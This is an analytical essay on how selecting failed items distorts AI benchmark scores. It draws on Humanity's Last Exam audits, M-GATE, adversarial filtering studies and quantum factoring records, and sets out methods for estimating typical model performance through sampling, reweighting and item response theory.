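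Across subjects, difficulty for students may be unrelated to difficulty for models. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked eighteen Vietnamese school exams by students' average marks and by models' marks. The rank correlation was 0.04 for the model Qwen3.5-27B and between −0.14 and 0.22 for five commercial models. Mathematics was the hardest exam for students, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, and Qwen got full marks on it. With only eighteen exams, a moderate correlation remains possible, but not the close match that the lower-bound argument would need.

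The largest recent test of easy items is Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026. It has 136 groups of four closely related prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on 18 current models. They used these runs to estimate how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it were given each of the four prompts in a group four times.

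| Model | Single attempts correct | All 16 correct, every group | All 16 correct, maths and symbols | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

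A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would meet the standard of sixteen correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The last two columns can still be compared with each other, because both use this standard. Every model in the table did worse on vision.

People showed the opposite pattern, getting 84% of the visual tasks right and 76% of those involving maths and symbols. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories that people found easier.

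The way Kelly and colleagues chose the tasks could have produced part of this correlation. They kept a prompt only if at least one model on a small panel had failed it at least once. In a category where models are strong, such as logical deduction, writers would have had to write trickier prompts to get a failure, and people would find those harder too. The selection also makes the error rates atypical of everyday use, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the writers had finished. People working without tools got 90.8% of the first prompts in the final groups right, which is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores.

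One group of spatial problems shows how sharp the changes can be. All four prompts had the same logic and had passed the audit, yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The 18 models together gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that prompt, and 11 in 324 attempts at the other three.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap with slightly older models. Its 85 visual problems include counting tangled loops and connected regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, even though it had strong results in reasoning and coding.

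Language models therefore resemble the sieve within a narrow kind of task and Fermat's method across different kinds. A good score on hard algebra problems is a reasonable lower bound for the score on easier algebra problems in the same format and language, with some allowance for e. It isn't a lower bound for the score on chart reading, although most people would call that task easier.

Progress on hard items doesn't guarantee progress on easy ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the items in six datasets by how well thousands of models had done on them. They found that training on only hard items, or only easy ones, didn't consistently improve performance across the whole range of difficulty.

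### Factoring records on easy numbers

If performance never improves as items get harder, a score on items easier than those in the intended use is an upper bound on typical performance in that use. Treating success on easy items as evidence about hard ones is a mistake that people have made several times in quantum computing.

In 1994 Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer factor numbers quickly. *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025) reviews what experimenters had factored since then. A group at IBM factored 15 in 2001, another group factored 21 in 2012, and an attempt at 35 in 2019 failed. The media called these results records, though the researchers didn't. Other groups announced that they had factored much larger numbers, including ten 2048-bit numbers reported in a 2024 paper that used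 a machine from the company D-Wave.

In each of those ten numbers, the two primes differ by only 2 or 6. If x is the whole number halfway between them, the primes are x − d and x + d, where d is 1 or 3, and their product N is x² − d². So N + 9 is x² if d is 3 and x² + 8 if d is 1. Its whole-number square root is x, and the remainder, 0 or 8, gives d. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program to do this on a VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. They ran it on an emulator and calculated that the real machine would take about 16.5 seconds per number.

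Gutmann and Neuhaus also report replications of the smaller quantum factoring results that needed no computer. One used an abacus to divide 15 by 3. In another, a dog barked three times to give 3, a factor of both 15 and 21.

Another problem, besides the choice of convenient numbers, was that the experimenters who factored 15 and 21 used their knowledge of the answer to simplify the calculation. This reduced the number of qubits (quantum bits) needed from 8 for 15 and 10 for 21 to just 2. In 2013, John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alex Vargo showed that the same trick "factors" any product of two different odd primes with two qubits, and they demonstrated it on a number with 20,000 digits.

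Gutmann and Neuhaus propose these conditions for future claims:

1. Someone outside the experiment draws two random primes of 64 or 128 bits. The primes must be far apart, and each must have a random, even mix of zeros and ones.
2. The experimenters receive only the product, and the outsider discards the primes.
3. Nobody uses an ordinary computer to turn the number into a different problem first.
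4. The experiment must factor ten such numbers.

The products have only 128 or 256 bits, and a cheap hobbyist computer can factor them. The conditions therefore allow numbers that are easy by ordinary standards, but they stop experimenters from picking numbers to suit the machine, which matters more for a method still at an early stage.

AI evaluators can copy most of these conditions. They can keep questions and answers private, forbid help tailored to the test, and require success on many items. The first condition is much harder to copy, because nobody has a procedure for drawing a random legal or medical question of known difficulty. A question about quantum field theory can be easy if a model can rule out three implausible options, just as a 2048-bit number can be easy to factor.

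### How hard items age

Cryptographers expect methods and computers to improve, and they respond by making keys longer. The same program can generate keys of any length, and cryptographers can use the formula for the number field sieve to estimate in advance that breaking a 2048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work as breaking a 1024-bit one. By the same formula, the rise in the factoring record during 2026 corresponds to roughly a sevenfold increase in work. A new method could make these estimates wrong, but until then cryptographers know approximately how much margin they have.

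Builders of hard AI test sets have no such formula. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated. To replace it, Epoch would have to ask mathematicians for new problems, and nobody could calculate how much harder those would be or how long they would stay hard for models.

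Items that look easy but that models fail can stop being difficult even sooner. Humanity's First Exam, completed in July 2026, includes only prompts that at least one leading model got wrong. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was answering correctly on 97.8% of single attempts.

A saturated hard set no longer separates the best models, but it gives the strongest lower bound, since H is close to 1. The bound still applies only to easier tasks of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra got 2.4% of the revised Tier 4 problems and 3.2% of its attempts at Humanity's First Exam wrong. The difference is within the margin of error, even though most people could make no progress on the Tier 4 problems and would solve nearly all of those in Humanity's First Exam.

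## What selecting failed items does to the score

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that AI models had failed. A question can pass that kind of filter because it is hard, because the models were unlucky, because they share a particular weakness, or because the answer key is wrong. All of these lower the scores on the finished test, and they distort them in different ways.

### Failures by chance

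Suppose again that 80% of the items in some use are easy for a model, 15% are medium and 5% are hard, and that it succeeds on 98%, 60% and 10% of them respectively. Its typical performance is about 88%. Suppose also that items in the same class are equally difficult and that the model's attempts are independent.

An evaluator gives the model every item once and keeps only the items it fails. At this point the model's score on the kept items is 0, because the evaluator has thrown out everything it got right. Its score on a second attempt depends on the mix of items that the evaluator kept. By Bayes' rule, the share of each class among the kept items is its original share times its failure rate, divided by the overall failure rate of 0.121:

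| Class of item | Original share | Chance of failure | Share of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 / 0.121 = 0.132 |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 / 0.121 = 0.496 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 / 0.121 = 0.372 |

The expected score on the second attempt is therefore

0.132 × 0.98 + 0.496 × 0.60 + 0.372 × 0.10 = 0.464.

The score rises from 0 to 46% even though the model hasn't changed, which is an example of regression to the mean. Anyone who used the first result as a baseline would think the model had improved a lot. The score is still far below 88% because the filter removed nearly all of the easy items.

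More generally, let p be the chance of success on an item, and let m and V be the mean and variance of p over the items in the use. The expected score on the second attempt is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = m − V/(1 − m).

In the example, m is 0.879 and V is about 0.050. If every item had the same chance of success, V would be 0 and the second score would equal typical performance, because every failure would be due to chance. If the model always solved some items and never solved the others, V would be m(1 − m) and the second score would be 0.

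An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck by keeping an item only if the model fails it several times in a row:

| Failures required | Share of items kept | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 13% | 50% | 37% | 46% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0% | 5% | 95% | 12% |

When selection requires five failures, almost all the remaining items really are hard for this model, and its score approaches the 10% it gets on hard items. The set is better for studying hard items, but the model's score on it is even further from its typical performance.

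Luck seems to have mattered much less for Humanity's Last Exam than in the example, since the models that screened its questions scored at most 8.0% on the finished set.

Luck can also affect decisions about which items to remove. To find questions that were too easy to answer with a web search, Phan and colleagues started with those that a model got right with search tools and wrong without them. A model can do this by chance even when searching doesn't help. They then checked each question by hand, which should have caught most such cases.

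### Weaknesses that models share

Selection can also be unfair to particular models. Suppose the panel is one model that fails 12 of 100 items. Model R, which another team built from the same base model, fails 10, including 6 of those 12. Model U, which is unrelated, fails 14, including 4 of the 12.

| Model | Correct on the 12 kept items | Correct on the other 88 | Correct on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
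| R, related to the panel model | 6 (50%) | 84 (95%) | 90 |
| U, unrelated | 8 (67%) | 78 (89%) | 86 |

R is the better model for this use, but U wins on the kept items. A model's score on them is

1 − (share of items that both models fail) / (share that the panel model fails),

so it depends on which items the model fails as well as on how many. U also does worse on the kept items than on the rest, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

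Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this with 18 language models of the time. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is tiny by current standards. They used each model in turn to filter four existing test sets, two on natural language inference and two on common sense. The filter, AFLite, works as follows:

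1. Train the filtering model on part of the training data and record the list of numbers with which it represents each item internally.
2. Train many simple classifiers to predict the right answer from those numbers, each on a different random part of the data.
3. Remove the items that the classifiers usually get right.
4. Repeat until a round removes few items.

The researchers then trained all 18 models separately and tested them on every filtered set. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder sets. On MNLI, one of the inference sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%.

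Models did especially badly on sets that their own base model had filtered. None rose in the ranking, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall. The copy that filtered the items and the copy that took the test were trained separately, so the weaknesses must have come largely from their shared base model.

The rankings also changed when the filtering model was unrelated to the models being compared. At least some of this was noise. On the inference sets filtered by strong models, all the scores lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could move a model several places. On the two common-sense sets, where scores stayed further apart, the stronger models still tended to score higher.

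Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same unfairness in Adversarial NLI, whose writers had revised their statements until a model failed. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. It later scored well below chance on the items from those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. This is weaker evidence than the filtering experiments, because writers in such projects had tested their items against only a few models.

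The study suggests that filtering with several different models might spread the disadvantage more evenly. However, in the two inference sets, where five people had originally labelled each item, every filtering model selected items on which those people disagreed, so using several models would not fix this problem. The stronger the filtering model, the lower the agreement. Some of these items may be difficult or ambiguous, but others are probably mislabelled.

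### Wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions a model fails raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer to such a question is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of the keys in a pool of 1,000 questions are wrong, and that a model answers 90% of the other questions correctly. If its answers never match a wrong key, it fails all 50 questions with wrong keys and 95 of the other 950. The evaluator keeps these 145 questions, about 34% of which have wrong keys. A model that answered every question correctly would score only about 66% on this set.

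If a share e of the keys is wrong and the model answers a share a of the sound questions correctly, the share of wrong keys among the kept questions is

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

If 5% of the questions in the original pool have wrong answer keys, wrong keys make up about 10% of the failed questions for a model that answers half of the sound questions correctly, and 84% for one that answers 99% of them. The same pool therefore produces a worse test set as the models used to filter it improve.

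Requiring several failures reduces the effect of bad luck but increases the share of kept items that have wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of the keys in the 80/15/5 example are wrong. If the evaluator keeps items that the model fails once, about 30% of the kept items have wrong keys. If the model has to fail five times, this rises to about 63%, because the model fails the items with wrong keys every time but gets most of the sound items right at least once.

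These figures are for a filter with no human checking. In practice, reviewers catch some wrong keys, and models sometimes match a wrong key by guessing or by making the same mistake as its writer. But the calculation shows how a test can end up with many bad keys even if its contributors were careful. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts got past the models. If questions with wrong keys nearly always got past, a 3% error rate among the attempts would have become about 16% among the questions sent to reviewers.

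### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that develops AI for science, published an audit of the exam's biology and chemistry questions. It found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published research. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

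Phan and colleagues replied with their own estimates. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the exam's answers in the public set and about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. Both figures are well below 29%, but the two audits counted different things. An answer can conflict with a published paper and still be right, and experts sometimes dispute correct answers or accept wrong ones. The result also depends on whether a question counts as faulty after one expert objects or only when several agree.

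*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger effort from Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several AI models then tried each question eight times, and a second group of experts used all of this evidence to decide whether the question was usable. If it was faulty but looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the experts chose from these or combined them.

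| Audit | Questions covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | Human and AI review against published research | About 29% incorrect or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues | Public set | Expert review | 15.4% disputed |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert review | About 18% disputed |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Two rounds of expert review, with AI models as a check | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 undecided |

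More questions may have been sound than the 668 (27%) in the last row. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. The reviewers lacked the expertise to settle the undecided questions. Among the questions that failed the first stage, most of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were undecided.

When the answer in the key was faulty, it was usually wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted. For example, one key attributed a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, to damage in the brain's reticular formation, but the correct answer was the midbrain.

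Zhai and colleagues also tested models on the questions without images, before and after the corrections. In the table below, "changed" questions are those whose wording or answer the reviewers altered. The last column is an estimate from the other four.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed, before | Changed, after | Unchanged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
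| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

For these four models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing, the changed ones make up about 26% of the set. That share is probably a better guide to how many faults affected scores than the 1,143 is, although it includes faulty questions as well as wrong keys.

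The corrected questions were relatively easy. By the same estimate, all seven models in the published results did at least as well on them as on the unchanged questions, and five did more than ten percentage points better. We would expect this if many of the corrected questions had passed the original filter because of a faulty question or key, since they didn't also have to be difficult. But the experts saw the models' answers while making corrections, which may have influenced some keys in the models' favour. The unchanged group also contains the undecided questions, some of which probably still have wrong keys.

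The corrections raised every model's overall score by 8 to 12 points but did not change the ranking of the seven models. In this case, the faults distorted the scores as measures of ability more than they distorted the comparison between models.

The exam's organizers also corrected it in April 2025, when they deleted questions in which people had correctly reported errors for a reward. Phan and colleagues found that models scored about the same afterwards, which isn't surprising because models were still failing nearly every question. If the organizers delete 5% of the questions, all of which a model had failed, a score of 8% rises only to 8.4%, while a score of 90% rises to nearly 95%.

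Phan and colleagues also describe HLE-Rolling, a version that the Center for AI Safety keeps correcting, using its own checks and outside experts. They intend researchers to switch to it once leading models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which wrong answer keys prevent scores from rising further. HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. Because corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions lower them, the difference between a model's scores on the two versions doesn't measure the effect of the errors.

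### How linguists wrote the M-GATE sentences

Few test builders have published enough to show how much selection changed their scores. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) did so for *M-GATE*, which the language company RWS released in August 2026 to test how well models know 30 languages. One part measures translation. In the other, the model reads a single sentence and says whether it contains a grammar or spelling mistake. This grammar test has 100 sentences in each language, half of them with errors.

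Three professional linguists wrote the sentences for each language, using features of grammar that English lacks. For example, the Finnish for "to Thailand" is "Thaimaahan", and one of the published samples uses the plausible but incorrect "Thaimaaseen". For English, they used difficult points such as the subjunctive. The errors had to be indisputable according to the language's official authorities. Burkert and colleagues also left out languages without a settled standard, such as Kurdish.

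As they wrote, the linguists ran each sentence through a panel of five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified if at least two models misjudged it, by missing a real error or objecting to a correct sentence. Burkert and colleagues left each company's strongest model off the panel because they didn't want the test to depend on the quirks of the models that would lead the ranking.

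The other two linguists then reviewed each sentence without seeing which models had failed on it, and either could exclude it by objecting. This check mattered because the linguists were paid only for sentences the panel failed on, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. About 83% of the candidates passed, leaving roughly 110 to 140 per language.

From these, Burkert and colleagues selected the 50 hardest sentences with errors and the 50 hardest without, ranked by how many panel models got them wrong. They adjusted the selection slightly so that the two groups had similar sentence lengths. They broke any remaining ties in favor of sentences that two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, more often got wrong.

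This procedure partly protects against each of the problems above. The panel models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their responses, so few sentences qualified because of one unlucky attempt. The two-of-five rule excluded sentences that only one model got wrong, and the review by other linguists removed many wrong labels. The hardest remaining sentences are still an unusual sample of the language.

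### M-GATE scores on hard and ordinary sentences

M-GATE reports grammar scores as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of erroneous sentences that the model flags and FN the number it misses. Let TN be the number of correct sentences that it accepts and FP the number that it wrongly flags. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The coefficient is 1 if every judgment is right, −1 if every judgment is wrong, and about 0 for guessing. If a model gives the same answer for every sentence, the formula divides by zero, so Burkert and colleagues count the score as 0.

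Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models on the test, flagged 78% of the erroneous sentences and accepted 58% of the correct ones. In a set of 100 that would be 39 true positives, 11 misses, 29 correct acceptances and 21 false alarms, so its MCC would be

(39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) = 900 / 2,449 ≈ 0.37.

The model's published score, a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) averaged over the languages, is 0.36. The model judged 68% of the sentences correctly. When half the sentences contain errors and the model wrongly accepts sentences about as often as it wrongly rejects them, the share it judges correctly is roughly (1 + MCC)/2.

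To find out how much of the difficulty came from selection, Burkert and colleagues ran five configurations (each a model with particular settings) on 541 sentences that had passed the linguists' review but weren't in the test.

| Configuration | MCC on 541 typical sentences | MCC on the hard test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
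| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.84 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 97% of the typical sentences correctly but 68% of the hard ones, and GPT-5.4 about 84% and 42%. Taken as a measure of ordinary proofreading, the hard-set scores would wrongly suggest that GPT-5.4 does worse than random guessing.

The gaps between models also changed. Claude Fable 5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.5 on the hard sentences, but on the typical ones they scored 0.89 and 0.90, a difference well within sampling error. GPT-5.4 came last on both sets.

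Burkert and colleagues used only sentences that had tricked at most one of the five panel models, so the panel's average accuracy on the 541 typical sentences must have been at least 80%. This is selection in the opposite direction, so their description of the sentences as having "no adversarial selection at all" isn't quite right. In the 80/15/5 example, if an evaluator kept only the items that the model got right, the model would score about 94% on a second attempt, instead of 88%. The scores on the typical sentences may therefore overstate how well the models do on ordinary text. However, the sentences came from linguists who were trying to trick models, which could make them harder than ordinary text. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

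Scores also fell steeply within the test set as the number of panel models that a sentence had tricked went up:

| Panel models tricked | Median MCC of all models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.35 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Part of the fall may instead have occurred because the sentences that more models misjudged were more likely to contain errors, and most models are better at accepting correct sentences than at spotting mistakes. But the fall is large and also affects models that were not on the panel, so a small change in the selection rule could have moved the typical model from slightly above chance to far below it.

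Selection also makes it impossible to compare languages. Nearly all models scored at or below chance on the Polish and Japanese sentences, while most did better than chance on the Nepali and Kinyarwanda ones. Each language has its own sentences, and the linguists may have found trickier ones in Polish, so these scores don't show that models know Kinyarwanda better than Polish.

### Testing whether the panel's relatives lose more

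A model can do worse than guessing because the test contains sentences that at least two panel models misjudged, so a model that judges sentences as the panel did will be wrong more often than right. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, which were on the panel, were among the lowest scorers. Qwen 3-235B, which had no connection with the panel, scored lowest, at −0.34. Some of the sentences evidently expose weaknesses that many models from different companies share.

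Burkert and colleagues tested whether models from the same companies as the panel models were at a particular disadvantage. For Meta's models, for example, they kept only the sentences that had tricked at least two of the four panel models from other companies. These sentences would have qualified even without Llama on the panel. This removed sentences that had tricked Llama and only one other panel model, so every model was likely to score higher. The researchers therefore compared the average gain of Meta's models with that of all the others, and did the same for each company on the panel.

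| Company | Model on the panel | Sentences left out of 3,000 | Extra gain in MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,196 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 2,198 | +0.07 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 2,299 | +0.07 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 2,405 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2,298 | −0.01 |

(The third column gives the number of sentences that remained.) Meta's models had lost the most from having a related model on the panel. Grok 4.1 Fast wasn't in the final ranking, so xAI's extra gain came entirely from the newer Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which had been at a disadvantage because Grok 4.1 Fast helped choose the sentences. This agrees with what Phang and colleagues found in 2021, and the two-of-five rule clearly didn't prevent the disadvantage.

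For OpenAI and Google, the effect was close to zero. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may have too little in common with the much older GPT-4o to make the same mistakes. Selection may still have lowered OpenAI's scores, since GPT-5.4 scored −0.16 on the selected sentences and 0.68 on the typical ones. The test compares one company's models with the rest, so it can't detect a drop that is equal for all of them. It also can't correct for the final tie-breaking, which put GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a slight disadvantage.

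None of this shows how many sentences in the test have the wrong label either. The high scores on the 541 typical sentences don't rule out many wrong labels, because a mislabelled sentence would appear to trick most of the panel and so would tend to end up among the hard sentences. The linguists who reviewed the sentences could see each other's verdicts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

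Burkert and colleagues point out that every sentence was judged correctly by at least one model at some point. But with only two possible answers and dozens of models, at least one model would probably match the label even if it were wrong. For 25 of the 3,000 sentences, fewer than 5% of attempts agreed with the label, and an auditor looking for labelling errors could start with those.

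## How to estimate typical performance

There are three main ways to estimate how often a model will succeed in ordinary use. An evaluator can test the model on a random sample of that use, reweight the results of an existing test, or fit a statistical model that predicts success from difficulty. The last two methods help when sampling is too expensive or nobody is using the AI model yet, but they rely on stronger assumptions.

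### Sampling the use

A company that wants to know how a model would do on its help desk questions can draw a few hundred of last month's questions at random, run the model on them and have someone mark the answers. The share of correct answers estimates typical performance, and nobody has to decide which questions are hard.

If the true success rate is p and the sample contains n questions, the 95% margin of error is about

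1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

In the 80/15/5 example, typical performance is 0.879, so a sample of 400 questions gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Narrowing it to one point takes about 4,100 questions. Detecting rare failures takes far larger samples. If the model fails on one question in 10,000, a sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing no failures. An evaluator would need about 30,000 questions without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

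The method assumes that next month's questions will resemble last month's. This may be wrong if people start asking harder questions once they notice that the model is good.

AI companies can estimate typical performance by sampling real conversations from their own products. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replays such conversations to predict how often an unreleased model will misbehave. It keeps the earlier messages and has the new model write only the next response. OpenAI tried this on four models and repeated the measurement on real traffic after release, and the predictions held up. However, the earlier replies in each conversation came from an older model, so the method can miss mistakes that build up over several of the new model's replies.

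Some tests based on real conversations are not random samples of them. In the system card for GPT-5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, OpenAI said that recent models were performing almost perfectly on its standard test of requests for disallowed content. It therefore introduced a harder set, Production Benchmarks, which it described as "representative of production data". A reader could easily take the error rate on this set for the error rate in everyday use. OpenAI is clearer in the card for GPT-5.5, where it says that it built the tests around cases its existing models weren't yet handling ideally, and that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". These tests measure propensity rather than capability, but selection affects both in the same way.

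The GPT-5.5 card also has OpenAI's results on prompts representative of ChatGPT use and on cases that users had flagged. Flagged cases are another hard set, and a new model that is only as good as the old one would probably look better on them because of regression to the mean.

M-GATE's builders reported Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on both hard items (0.36) and ordinary items (0.94), but evaluators seldom publish both. Some organizations now measure models on their own work instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the performance of coding agents in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs a trained model).

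Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, though they included the top two models on its general index of AI capabilities. A high position on an index therefore doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job.

### Reweighting by kind of item

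OpenAI's agents did much better on training-run checks than on inference coding, so their overall success rate depends on the mix of tasks. A team using the same agents for 90% training-run checks and 10% inference coding could expect a success rate of about 74%, while a team with the opposite mix could expect about 30%.

An evaluator can make this adjustment for any test whose items fall into kinds. Let w₁ to w_K be the shares of K kinds of item in the use, and let s₁ to s_K be the model's success rates on test items of those kinds. Then the estimate of typical performance is

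T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K.

The shares have to come from data on the use, such as a count of help-desk questions by topic. The formula doesn't include the number of test items of each kind. The table applies the formula to a test of 400 items, most of them hard, with the success rates from the 80/15/5 example.

| Class of item | Items in the test | Expected correct | Success rate | Share of the use | Contribution to T |
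|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 19.6 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.784 |
| Medium | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| Hard | 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| All items | 400 | 97.6 | 0.244 | 1.00 | 0.879 |

The raw score is 24%, but the reweighted estimate is 88%, which is correct. The estimate is still imprecise because only 20 easy items represent 80% of the use. If the model does as expected on the other items, the estimate is 85.5% when it gets 19 of the easy items right and 89.5% when it gets all 20 right.

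A better design would make about 56% of the items easy, 37% medium and 7% hard. Medium items get more than their 15% share because the results on them vary the most. With this mix, an evaluator needs about 1,540 items for a margin of one percentage point, compared with 4,100 in a simple random sample. A test whose mix of items differs from actual use can therefore need fewer items than one that matches it, provided the evaluator knows the weights and has a rough idea of the success rates in advance.

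Reweighting fails if the test lacks a kind of item that occurs in actual use. Suppose the test has no easy items. The medium and hard items contribute 0.095 to the estimate, but the easy ones could contribute from 0 to 0.80, so typical performance could be between 0.095 and 0.895. Rescaling the remaining weights to 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.475, but this assumes that the model does no better on easy items than on the others. If the lower-bound argument applies, the model succeeds on at least 60% of easy items, so typical performance is between 0.575 and 0.895, a range of 32 percentage points.

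The method also assumes that test items of a given kind are as difficult as items of that kind in actual use. If a test builder keeps only the medium items that a panel of models failed, the measured success rate on medium items will be too low, and no choice of weights can correct it. Sorting items by subject has the same problem, since biology questions written for professors differ from those people ask at home.

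Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, examined how much average scores depend on the mix of items. They tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and used the models' responses to sort each benchmark's items into clusters. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs physics, chemistry and geography. They then removed items that were very similar to others, taking more from the less balanced benchmarks. Accuracy barely changed on the balanced benchmarks but shifted significantly on the unbalanced ones.

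Their measure of balance, harmony, is highest when the clusters are about equally large and a model does about equally well on each. Reweighting the clusters can change the model's average only if its accuracy differs between them. If a model succeeds on 80% of the items in every cluster, its average is 80% whatever the weights, even if harmony is low because one cluster makes up most of the test.

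### Predicting success from difficulty

Item response theory, which educational testers use to score exams, replaces kinds of item with a continuous scale of difficulty. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. If ability equals difficulty, P is one half. If ability is one unit above difficulty, P is 62% when a is 0.5, 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. Items with high discrimination therefore sharply separate models that usually succeed from those that usually fail.

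To estimate these numbers, researchers collect the results of many models on the same items and find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable. They can then estimate a new model's ability by testing it on some of the items. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can interpret θ = 2 only if we know the items' difficulties on the same scale.

The formula also shows which items are best for measuring ability. A small increase in θ raises P by aP(1 − P) per unit, while the random variation in one response has variance P(1 − P). Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives the item's information:

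I = a²P(1 − P).

An item provides the most information, a²/4, when P is one half. The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, about 13 items that the model answers correctly 98% of the time provide as much information as one item it answers correctly half the time.

Suppose that two models have abilities of 0 and 0.5, and that a is 1. Their success rates are 44% and 56% on items with difficulty 0.25, 4.7% and 7.6% on items with difficulty 3, and 98.2% and 98.9% on items with difficulty −4. The same difference in ability is much easier to detect with items near the models' level.

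### Why a score on hard items is not enough

If we know a and the difficulties of two groups of items, we can convert a success rate on one into a success rate on the other. The formula is equivalent to

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a(θ − b).

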